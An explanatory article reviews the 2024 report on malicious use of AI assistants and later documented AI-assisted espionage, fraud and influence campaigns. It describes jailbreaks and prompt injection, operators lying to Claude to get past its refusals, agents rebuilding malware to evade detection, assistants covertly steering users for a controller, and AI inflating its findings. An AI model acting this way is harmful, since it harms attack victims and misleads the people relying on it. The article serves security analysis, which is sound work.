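# Preventing malicious use of advanced AI assistants for cyberattacks, fraud and disinformation

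## What the 2024 report warned of and recommended

An AI assistant is a program that takes instructions in ordinary language and carries out tasks. People use assistants to write, search, plan trips and program. Thieves can also use them to write convincing letters that appear to come from a bank, and propagandists can use them to write angry messages from a hundred made-up citizens. AI developers, security researchers and governments are now working to prevent such malicious use while keeping assistants useful.

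*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) examines how assistants would affect their users and society once millions of people relied on them, and treats malicious use as one part of that much larger problem. Gabriel and Manzini (2024) announced the report on April 19 in a post of the same title on the website of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Its eighth chapter, "Malicious Uses", is by Mikel Rodriguez, Andrew Trask, Vijay Bolina, Geoff Keeling and Iason Gabriel. The report is a work of foresight, and its introduction states that it contains many empirical conjectures and will have missed some risks.

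The report defines an advanced AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural-language interface whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in one or more domains and in line with the user's expectations. In the standard example, the assistant books a restaurant by asking what food the user likes, checking the calendar, searching the web, offering options and filling in the restaurant's form. A calculator does not qualify because it performs its task in a predetermined way.

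The definition deliberately has no moral content, so under it an assistant that competently plans a fraud for a fraudster is working properly. Gabriel and colleagues instead treat this as a failure of alignment. They consider an assistant misaligned if it favours its user too heavily at society's expense, and they give guardrails loose enough to permit malicious use as an example.

### Use and abuse

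Chapter 8 distinguishes malicious use from malicious abuse. Malicious use is intentionally using AI to cause harm, whether or not the act is a crime. For example, a criminal might have an assistant write messages that trick people out of their passwords. Malicious abuse is exploiting the AI system itself, as when an attacker extracts private records from a model's training data.

The chapter credits this pair of terms to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report that grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford, which Trask attended. This somewhat overstates the report's role. It defined "malicious use" loosely, as all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and covered both people who deploy AI and people who compromise an AI system. The paired wording was in use by November 2020, when it appeared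 in the title of a joint study by Europol, a United Nations crime research institute and the security company Trend Micro, which eucrim covered in *Report on Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*. *Artificial Intelligence Crime* (2022) then sorted cases into four types of abuse and four of use.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditing AI systems, still puts attacks on AI and harmful misuse of AI in separate sub-groups. The distinction matters because the victim and the remedy often differ. But one crime can involve both, because an attacker may have to defeat an assistant's safeguards before misusing it.

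### Why assistants might change the risk

The chapter starts by acknowledging that people can steal data, meddle in an election or flood a website with lies without AI. Its central claim is that AI without proper safeguards can change misuse risks "in kind and in degree".

The argument about degree is mostly economic, and Brundage and colleagues had already set it out in some detail. Phishing is the practice of posing as someone trustworthy to extract information or money. Ordinary phishing sends one crude message to many people and makes a profit despite a very low success rate. Spear phishing tailors the message to its target and works better, but someone has to choose the victim, research their friends and colleagues, and write something plausible. That takes skilled labour, so attackers have had to choose between reaching many people and deceiving a few of them well. Software that does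 the research and writing reduces this trade-off. More people can carry out attacks, existing attackers can attack more often, and victims who were not worth the effort before become worth it. Chapter 8 summarises this as bad actors working with "microprecision" at the "macroscale".

The 2024 report identifies four capabilities that were new to AI assistants, which developers were then adding to systems that were still mostly text chatbots.

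The report discusses external tools first and bases most of its argument on them. An assistant with access to other software can act on websites as well as read them, and one that can run the code it writes can expand what it is able to do. Better reasoning and planning let an assistant handle tasks with many dependent steps. Memory makes it more personal, which puts more private information at risk. Memory also means that the assistant's behaviour may drift over time, which makes a safety test a less reliable guide to how it will behave months later. The report gives less support for its concern about multimodality, the ability to handle images, sound and video as well as text. It states only that multimodality makes assistants more powerful and may have privacy and security consequences.

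### Three dangers, and a fourth

The first danger is offensive cyber operations, which are attacks meant to enter, disrupt or destroy computer systems and networks. The report predicts that assistants will help with spear phishing by imitating a trusted correspondent's style and creating the urgency or fear that makes people act before they think. It also predicts that they will help find software flaws. The most valuable are "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which the software's maker does not know about. Finding them by hand has usually taken the resources of a state or a technically sophisticated group. Assistants that write code could also let people with little programming skill produce malicious software, or vary it so often that antivirus programs fail to recognise it.

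The evidence for these forecasts was slight in April 2024. For novices, the report cites discussions on underground forums, found by the security company Check Point, about building hacking tools with AI. These discussions show interest but are little evidence of success. For malware that keeps changing its form, the report cites proof-of-concept work by researchers. It also says that the AI tools then available for penetration testing, in which a tester mounts an authorised attack to find weaknesses, could manage only operations of easy to medium difficulty. Still, this was more evidence than Brundage and colleagues had in 2018, when they knew of no publicly documented AI-based attack, and real cases have accumulated since the 2024 report.

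Defenders gain from the same abilities. An assistant can read huge volumes of network records after a break-in, speed up the response, and catch common mistakes in code before release. The chapter therefore calls assistants a "double-edged sword", but it does not estimate whether attackers or defenders benefit more.

Attacks on the assistants themselves are the second danger. Ordinary hacking usually exploits a programmer's mistake. These attacks exploit weaknesses inherent in how the models work, so correcting a line of code may not remove them. Two kinds recur throughout the literature:

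- A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model do what its safeguards are meant to refuse. The attacker is normally the user.
- A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an assistant reads, such as an email or a web page, which the assistant then follows against its user's wishes. The user is normally the victim, and may never see the text that caused the trouble.

Banning a dishonest customer may stop repeated jailbreaks, but it doesn't protect an honest customer whose assistant reads an email containing a prompt injection. The 2024 report described the severity of jailbreaks as "somewhat limited" while assistants mainly produced text, and predicted that it would grow as assistants took on higher-stakes actions. It predicted that prompt injection would also become more severe once assistants had access to the internet, to other companies' software and possibly to a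 computer's operating system.

The 2024 report puts theft under the same heading. In a membership inference attack, someone works out from a model's behaviour whether particular records, such as a patient's medical file, were in its training data. In model extraction, someone queries a publicly available model to reconstruct the valuable parts of it. Both attacks exploit the query access that a company has to give customers in order to sell a model.

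The third danger is harmful content at scale, and the chapter gives three reasons to expect more of it. The quality of generated content has risen, so a campaign aimed at a foreign population no longer has to hire people who speak its language. The cost of producing content has fallen, though the chapter does not give a figure for the saving. Finally, a model that has information about its reader can tailor what it writes, which "could be more persuasive". The word "could" is justified, because whether tailored content changes what readers believe is an empirical question.

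The 2024 report describes several forms the harm might take, including sexual or degrading images of real people made without their consent. An assistant with access to email and social media could also send out these images or use them for blackmail. Other forms include fraudulent websites and applications that collect card numbers and passwords from people who mistake them for real services.

The chapter's opening summary lists only these three dangers, but its conclusion adds a fourth, authoritarian surveillance and censorship, which the body of the chapter also discusses. Phones, cars, homes and social media accounts all produce personal data, and an assistant that can link this data would help a government identify and target particular citizens. This danger differs from the others because a government that watches its critics may be acting within its own laws, and most of the chapter's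 remedies depend on governments to help with enforcement.

### Harm without an attack

The chapter gives only two paragraphs to its hardest case, an assistant controlled by someone malicious. An assistant is valuable because it makes or improves decisions for its user, but the user has to give it some authority to get that benefit. Whoever controls the assistant gains that authority too. A malicious controller can misuse it just by nudging the user's decisions slightly and steadily.

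Suppose a man asks his assistant each month where to put his savings, and each time it slightly favours funds that pay its controller. Nobody has broken into anything or deceived the assistant, and each recommendation might be defensible on its own. The 2024 report observes that such conduct might be legal, might not violate any terms of service and may be difficult to recognise. It adds that one assistant, or a few, might come to guide the behaviour of many others, in which case a single controller could reach a very large number of people.

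Defences against phishing and jailbreaks look for something that resembles an attack, such as a forbidden request, a stolen password or a suspicious program. The evidence of this problem would instead be a pattern across thousands of ordinary answers. If the controller is also the company that runs the assistant, the party best placed to see the pattern has a reason to hide it. The 2024 report leaves the problem to future research, and none of its recommendations addresses it directly.

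### The recommendations

The chapter groups its proposals under three headings: responsible development and deployment; research on AI security; and visibility, incentives and enforcement. The first group is the most concrete, with six practices that developers have since adopted in part.

- Red teaming, in which experts deliberately attack a system in order to find its weaknesses. The authors want it to grow from isolated attempts to break one safety rule into full simulations with realistic attackers, and to cover the infrastructure around a model as well as the model.
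- A review before deployment, to decide how much harm the worst misuses could do and which restrictions they justify.
- Engagement with outsiders, including access to models for independent security researchers.
- Monitoring after deployment, to detect attempted misuse and to follow the effects of successful misuse across the population.
- Rapid response, meaning the ability to disable or limit an assistant's actions, or its connections to other software, when an unforeseen misuse appears.
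- Responsible disclosure, a structured way for developers and researchers to pass worrying findings to other developers, third parties or regulators. The authors suggest borrowing from cybersecurity, where they see protection from liability as a reason for companies to report flaws.

The list's most important warning, in the entry on monitoring, is not to "over-index on pre-deployment malicious use mitigations". Some risks are visible in an assistant's abilities before release, but the report argues that many more will come from the way people connect it to their surroundings. A model that passes every laboratory test may, a month later, be connected to an email account, a payment system and a plug-in that its developer never examined. The point about memory supports the same conclusion, since an assistant that changes with use is no longer quite the one the testers saw. If this is right,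 pre-release review and red teaming can only be the first part of preventing misuse.

The report criticizes the division of misuse research into separate fields, chiefly cybersecurity and adversarial machine learning (the study of attacks on models), and calls for joint work, shared data sets and common evaluation methods. According to the report, many of the failures it describes should also become less likely in robustly aligned models. This holds only if alignment is understood in the report's broad sense, because a model that was completely loyal to its user would help a malicious user do harm.

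Under the third group of recommendations, governments should acquire technical expertise, help build up independent red teams, share threat intelligence, and encourage companies to report incidents. Governments and laboratories should also prepare and rehearse crisis plans together. The heading mentions enforcement, but the text beneath it doesn't specify any rules to enforce or penalties for breaking them.

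### What is missing, and what evidence can test

The chapter does not rank its proposals or estimate their costs, so it does not help a company that can afford only two of the six practices decide which two to adopt. It also does not define a measure of success. A rise in banned accounts, for example, could mean that monitoring had improved or that misuse had grown.

Chapter 8's largest omission is open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Monitoring and rapid response work only if the developer runs the assistant and can watch it or switch it off, and the developer of an open-weight model can do neither. The omission is odd, given that Brundage and colleagues had treated openness as one of their four priorities for research. They discussed assessing the risks of a result before publishing it, and licensing schemes under which customers use a capability through a central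 provider without holding the underlying code. But they thought limits on the spread of code were unlikely to succeed fully on their own, because some people would not comply and well-resourced attackers could resort to espionage.

Several of the chapter's claims are nonetheless definite enough to check against what attackers and developers have done since. Showing that assistants lower the skill barrier would take cases of people doing with an assistant what they plainly could not have done alone; forum chatter is not enough. The claims that content has become cheaper and more persuasive need separate checks, because the first could be true while the second is false. If the chapter is right that many risks emerge only in use, developers who monitor their systems after release should keep finding kinds of misuse that their pre-release tests missed.

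## Cyberattacks carried out with AI assistants

When Chapter 8 appeared, there was little evidence of hacking with AI assistants. That changed in September 2025, when the AI company Anthropic noticed a group using its assistant, Claude, to break into companies and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) is the main source for the case. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. MITRE, a non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attackers and their methods, later listed the group more cautiously as "likely China nexus".

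### The GTG-1002 campaign

The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of break-ins. Some coverage counted all the targets as breached. CyberScoop's otherwise careful article *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* puts the number of breached organisations at 30 or more.

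The operators ran Claude in an agent framework, which is software that lets a model use tools and carry out many steps in a row with little human input. A person picked the target. Claude surveyed the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and prepared a way in, then waited for a person to approve the break-in. Once inside, it gathered login details and tested which systems they gave access to, and a person approved access to the most sensitive ones. Claude then sorted the data it found by likely intelligence value, and a person decided what to take. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

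Anthropic estimates from the speed and volume of the requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. This estimate covers intrusions that were already under way, and because it is based on requests to Claude, it can hardly include the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, estimated that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without Claude. But he told CyberScoop that people built the framework, and that this was the hardest part of the whole system.

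Claude also produced login details that did not work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The operators therefore had to check all its results, and Anthropic regards these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The case also involves both use and abuse, which Chapter 8 distinguishes. Claude's training should have led it to refuse, so the operators lied about who they were and what the work was for. The deception worked long enough for the campaign to start, but the sustained activity eventually exposed it.

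### Doubts about the account

Nearly everything known about GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic, which holds the logs and did not name the victims. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the company had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of attacking computers, that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* makes the same objection and adds that the campaign had limited success. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms and research laboratories. Anthropic's later reports on other groups include some indicators.

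Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, pointed out that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had truly accelerated and which ordinary hacking software could have done as well. Beaumont thought the techniques were all standard ones that existing defences could detect. Anthropic concedes much of this, since it found that the group relied overwhelmingly on common, freely available tools. It claims that the coordination of those tools was new, but the published evidence is weakest on this point. It consists of a few worked examples, with no record of how often Claude failed or how often a person had to step in.

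Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, wondered why Chinese state hackers would use an American company's closely watched model, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. This is speculation, but it affects how far we can generalise from the case. A group that cared more about secrecy could run a model on its own computers, and no AI company would be able to report the attack.

These critics questioned how new the campaign was and how much AI contributed to it, and one company's account of a single campaign could not settle either point. None of them disputed that the campaign happened.

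### Spies and thieves in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes later operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, so they show what some attackers managed but are weak evidence about typical misuse.

GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage group. In line with earlier public reporting, Anthropic links it to the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and makers of military drones. It took mail records from at least eight organisations, and it also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

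GTG-20006 stands out because it had AI agents monitor whether security products recognised its malware. When a product did, the agents altered and rebuilt the program until it was no longer recognised. Defenders normally study a piece of malware and write a signature that identifies it, which forces the attacker to spend time and money on a replacement. Anthropic concludes that AI has, "at least in theory", shifted this burden back onto defenders, but it gives no figures for how quickly the agents worked or how long the rebuilt malware went undetected.

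The second case involves ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it unless the victim pays. Anthropic found several operators whom it suspects of being affiliates, each with their own methods. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press for a ransom. Another suspected affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to extract data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. In one intrusion, the attackers used a single stolen credential to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. At an energy company, the operators said they could control the electric-vehicle chargers in customers' homes, but Anthropic reports this only as a claim.

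According to Anthropic, the operators often did not understand the systems they were stealing from and left the details to the AI. They also stole victims' credentials for AI services. They used one stolen credential to attack other organisations for about three weeks, while the victim paid the bill and the activity appeared under the victim's name.

### What the counts measure

Striking cases do not show how common such attacks are. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared each account's activity with MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

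The study includes only banned accounts with enough detail to identify the techniques used, so the 832 accounts are not a random sample, even of banned accounts. This selection probably favours busy users over people who tried something once and left. The study also acknowledges that better detection may account for part of the rise. If Anthropic's systems became better at spotting serious attackers during the year, the later accounts would look more dangerous even if attackers had not changed. Nor can the study establish one of its headline findings, that the number of attackers using AI is growing, because it measures only shares within a selected group.

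The score also does not predict whether an attack will succeed. It combines how threatening the person seems, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. These are added rather than multiplied because multiplying would give a score of zero whenever one was missing. Someone who builds working malware but has no known victim therefore still gets a substantial score. That is sensible for a company deciding which accounts to investigate first, but it means that a rise from 33% to 56% shows that the accounts looked more worrying, not that they did more damage.

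The more informative finding may be that about 69% of the attackers used Claude to develop tools, mainly malware. Only 54 of the 832, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means going from one computer to another inside a network they had already breached. Most were preparing attacks, and few had the model conduct one. Anthropic stated in September that AI directly executed or orchestrated most of the operations it described. That differs from this pattern but is compatible with it, because the September report covers hand-picked cases and runs five months later.

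By November 17, 2026, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker run outside Anthropic, had logged 289 incidents since January 2023 in which a source stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. Its editors also recorded whether the AI did some of the attack work itself or only assisted a person.

| Year | Reported incidents | AI did attack work |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
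| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 (45%) |

The editors stress that these are counts of published reports, so attacks that nobody wrote up are missing. Companies now look harder for AI in attacks and have more reason to publicise it, which accounts for some of the growth. The editors class the evidence of AI use as confirmed in 146 of the 289 cases, and only 57 have two or more independent publishers. "Hacking" is also a loose label, since all five entries from 2023 involve a cloned voice or face. Still, greater attention alone would not obviously raise the share of incidents in which AI did the attacking from 16% to 45%. Reporters may well have come to prefer autonomous cases because they made better stories, which could also have raised the share, but a real shift seems the likelier explanation for most of the change because many separate investigators describe one.

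### A new threshold and old weaknesses

Two of those investigators published within eight days of each other in November 2026, and at first sight they disagree. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from Google's threat intelligence group, is subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", where "agentic" means that AI agents carry out steps of an attack themselves. The British government's cybersecurity agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), titled its post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*.

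*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google's analysts saw attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of software flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". The evidence came from a server that one attacker had left exposed. It held a framework that turned newly released security patches into working attacks on web applications without a human operator. A year earlier, GTG-1002's operators had still approved each break-in. But this was one server, and its owner had labelled the system a "pilot". Google also has a commercial interest in the finding. On the same day, it used the shift to autonomous attacks to promote its own defensive product in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (Google, 2026).

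The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were combining freely available agent frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One of these frameworks was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October. But the agency found that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The frameworks are also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now.

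Both accounts can be true, because Google's threshold concerns who does the work and the NCSC's reassurance concerns which weaknesses that work exploits. Markovic quotes Google's analysts making the same point, that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same" while speed and scale have changed.

Old weaknesses can still be serious. Organisations often take weeks to install a patch, and they have mostly avoided harm because attackers needed time too. A framework that produces an attack soon after the patch appears leaves them much less time, even if it discovers no new weaknesses. The NCSC similarly warns that an agent can find in minutes a forgotten password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

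The NCSC's finding of no new weaknesses is based on the incidents it has seen. It is a fair summary of the wave of attacks that began in September, but other investigators have seen attackers use AI on previously unknown flaws. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026), summarising earlier research by Google's team, reports the first criminal use of a zero-day exploit that the team believes AI helped to develop. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, whose automated research on network equipment yielded more than a dozen possible zero-day findings in one month.

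### How much harder the tasks have become

Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates advanced models, show how outdated Chapter 8's "easy to medium" limit on AI hacking tools is. Taking over one of AISI's simulated company networks requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could do this in three of ten attempts, making it the first model to succeed, though the network was small and weakly defended.

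AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes tests on a much harder network, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run, and found routes its designers had not intended. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

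AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off and no security team watching the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. A real company might have noticed the intrusion partway through, especially given the noise that the NCSC describes. The test shows that the models' abilities are far beyond "medium" when nobody is trying to stop them, but it does not measure how often a customer using the public version could steal from a defended company.

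Even in raw capability, AI models still have room to improve. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges built from real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a very large gain, but more than 60% of the challenges remained unsolved.

Attackers in the documented cases mostly used weaker models than these. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable classes of model, which carry extra safeguards, and the attackers described by the NCSC relied on cheap open models or resold access. If similar abilities become available through those routes, November's incidents will be a poor guide to later attacks. The NCSC seems to agree, judging by the title of its next post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

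### Skill, labour and the defenders' share

Anthropic now goes further than Chapter 8's forecast about unskilled attackers, stating that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its best examples support a narrower claim. In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, exploited a previously undocumented flaw in common website software, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. One person did what might once have needed a team, but nobody has shown what this person could have done without Claude, and someone who builds custom scanning software and manages a set of AI agents may not be a beginner. Two members of GTG-10007 were undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one of them had already interned at a security company.

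The affiliates who robbed systems they did not understand are closer to what Chapter 8 describes. So is a result from Guru and colleagues, who found that an attacker's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score (a correlation of 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match). In the second half of their study, they also saw more low- and mid-skill users asking for help with live operations, but their data do not record who succeeded.

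In 2025, building the framework was the hard part of GTG-1002's operation and took skilled people. By September 2026, Anthropic reports, anyone could download frameworks that reproduce much of the same scaffolding. This change is the best reason to expect the barrier to attacks to keep falling. There is strong evidence that assistants save labour. The evidence that they substitute for skill is suggestive and getting stronger, but it does not yet include a clear case of a novice doing something serious that they could not have done without an assistant.

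Defenders have also benefited from AI. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from GTG-1002, and CyberScoop notes that in 2025 an AI tool from the start-up XBOW topped the leaderboards of programmes that pay people for reporting flaws. When such a tool finds a flaw first, the maker can repair it before an attacker exploits it. But the repair helps only after customers install it, and in the meantime the patch can show attackers where to look, as happened with Google's exposed server. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to favour attackers in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. For now, his agency recommends established good practice, and Martin quotes its judgement that this would prevent "nearly everything the NCSC has seen".

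## Fraud and influence campaigns

Chapter 8 traces both fraud and political manipulation to deceptive content becoming cheaper, better written and more closely tailored to its reader. But an assistant that writes well makes a large difference only if writing was the hard part, and both activities involve more than writing. Swindlers must also find people, win their trust and get them to pay, and propagandists must reach an audience that does not know who is speaking and change what it thinks.

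### Romance and recovery scams

One of the operations Anthropic shut down was a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud their users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes, step by step, a similar scam that OpenAI calls "Date Bait" and thinks was very likely run from Cambodia. OpenAI divides scams into a "ping" that makes contact, a "zing" that stirs up emotion and a "sting" that takes the money.

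The scammers used ChatGPT to help write paid social media advertisements for a dating and escort service, aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements linked to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent targets to the messaging app Telegram. There, staff using ChatGPT took over, with some of the work automated. A "mentor" pressed the target to complete a series of "tasks", each costing more than the last. In one letter, the scammers demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct an invented data error. (This is about $1,200, but OpenAI's caption gives $12,000, apparently by mistake.) Once a victim had paid as much as they could, the scammers blocked them.

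The scammers also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to write daily reports listing how much they hoped to extract from each target.

So AI helped at every stage, but the business still employed Indonesian speakers and paid for targeted advertisements, which OpenAI thinks were a key driver of engagement. The models probably let each worker keep more conversations going, though nobody has figures for the same business without them. OpenAI's evidence is mostly what the scammers typed. It suggests that they had hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either number.

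Language was more of an obstacle for the scammers in OpenAI's second case, "False Witness". Also very likely in Cambodia, they approached people who had already lost money to fraud and posed as American lawyers who could get it back. They invented at least six law firms, impersonated real attorneys, and ran a website that imitated the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. They used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from targets, sometimes asking for "American English" or a lawyer's style. Someone who writes poor English cannot easily pass as a New York attorney, so ChatGPT supplied fluency that the deception needed. They also used it to make fake bar membership cards and to write confidentiality agreements meant to discourage victims from seeking help. The FBI issued a public warning about the scam, which it said targeted the elderly in particular.

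Criminals also use assistants to build websites. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate in Anthropic's report used Claude to develop an online shop for stolen payment card records, with a map of the cardholders' addresses. This person already ran a large automated system for harvesting passwords and keys, so Claude probably saved them labour more than it provided a skill they lacked.

### Click rates and losses

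Unlike case files, an experiment can show how much better AI-written messages work than human ones. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 participants in four groups and counted how many clicked the link (*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*).

| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing email (control) | 12% |
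| Human experts | 54% |
| AI, with no human help | 54% |
| AI, with a person checking and adjusting | 56% |

The AI tool also researched each target, and its findings were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. This is good evidence for Chapter 8's argument that AI makes tailored messages cheap. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large, though that figure comes from a cost model, not from observed crime.

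The experiment had only about 25 people in each group, so it could have missed a difference of 20 percentage points between the AI and the experts. The gap between 12% and 54% is much harder to explain by chance, but it comes from comparing a tailored email with a crude one, so it is better evidence about tailoring than about AI. A click is also only the first step towards a loss, since the victim still has to type in a password or send money.

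Heiding and Lermen (2025) later tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, and about 11% fell for them. This shows that the emails can work on a group that fraudsters often target. The study had no matching set of human-written emails, so it does not show that AI made them more effective. The rate was lower than in the first trial, but the messages also differed, so the result does not mean that older people are harder to fool than the participants in that trial.

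Official loss figures do not show how much AI contributes to fraud. The FBI's annual internet crime report counts complaints from victims, who seldom know whether a person or a program wrote the messages. A tally of complaints that mention AI would miss many cases and include others in which AI made no difference to the outcome. Total losses also rise and fall with the price of cryptocurrency, the number of people who report, and the size of the criminal workforce, so AI could have caused most of the increase in a record year or almost none of it.

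Even so, cheap content should help fraudsters more than propagandists. A romance scammer who takes a thousand dollars from one person in ten thousand makes a profit if reaching each person costs less than ten cents. A government trying to change a country's opinion of Ukraine gains far less from convincing one reader.

### Measuring how far a campaign spreads

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to shift public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Investigators commonly grade these operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. Its six categories describe how far the material spreads beyond the accounts that planted it.

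- Category One is activity on one platform, OpenAI explains, with no evidence of breakout.
- Category Two covers several platforms, but in OpenAI's wording there is "no evidence that real people picked up or widely shared their content".
- Category Three adds some signs of a real audience. CFR's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a fake think tank at the low end of this category. It had built an elaborate institution with supposed expert affiliates, and most of its posts still drew few views.
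- In Category Four, news media carry the material to their own audiences.
- In Category Five, politicians or celebrities amplify it.
- Category Six is for operations that bring about a policy response or a call to violence.

The scale measures spread, and a campaign can spread widely without changing anyone's mind. Ratings also depend on what investigators can see. In October 2024, OpenAI put an operation that used an AI newsreader in Category Three, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, the French government's agency against foreign digital interference, and independent researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional.

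### Nine thousand articles and one radio station

The GTG-54002 campaign is close to a pure test of how much cheap content helps an influence operation. Anthropic traced it to a French digital advertising agency. The agency seems to have sold influence to clients, since the political slant changed from one job to the next. The operators had Claude write articles, or rewrite real journalists' work with a slant for each national audience. They published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, on roughly 70 invented news sites with invented reporters. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 fake accounts commented on the stories.

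Hardly anyone responded to the operation, which Anthropic rated Category Two. Anthropic says it stopped the work early, before the network could build a real audience, so the failure is a little less informative than it looks. The operators had written the articles to raise the sites' search rankings, which takes time, and most of the commenting accounts dated only from June and July 2025. Still, the sites drew very little attention despite averaging more than 120 articles each. The volume may even have helped expose the network. In September 2025, its sites published nearly identical articles about the Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

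In the GTG-04001 campaign, a Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to turn pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into scripts and posts for the radio station Radio Lengo Songo. According to investigators at All Eyes On Wagner, the Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. The operator also had Claude draft employment contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and a system for scoring staff articles, which helped determine who was dismissed. The station broadcast the material daily, and Telegram channels and local news outlets spread it further. Anthropic rated the campaign Category Four.

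Claude did much the same job in both operations. The second reached more people because Wagner had paid for a transmitter years before Claude was available. AI saved editorial and office labour, which matters to an operation with few staff, but a shortage of that labour had not limited its audience.

Four people working with Russian state media used Claude as a kind of sub-editor, and some of its output went out through Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT. Anthropic matched individual pieces to what the outlets published, and one of them, a Telegram post, had only about 2,000 views. Access to an established channel guarantees that material goes out, but it is weaker evidence of how many people pay attention to it.

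### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* presented two campaigns that used seemingly independent organisations and bylines. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* that OpenAI rated the Russian campaign, "Dark Clark", Category Five and the Iranian one, "Bogus Bylines", Category Four. OpenAI had never before disrupted a Category Five operation.

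Dark Clark's front was the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The Russians appear to have controlled it through a fictitious woman named Mia Clark. To give the front people whom others would trust, they recruited local researchers who, as far as OpenAI can tell, did not know whom they were working for. Much of the centre's published material was these researchers' original work, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026).

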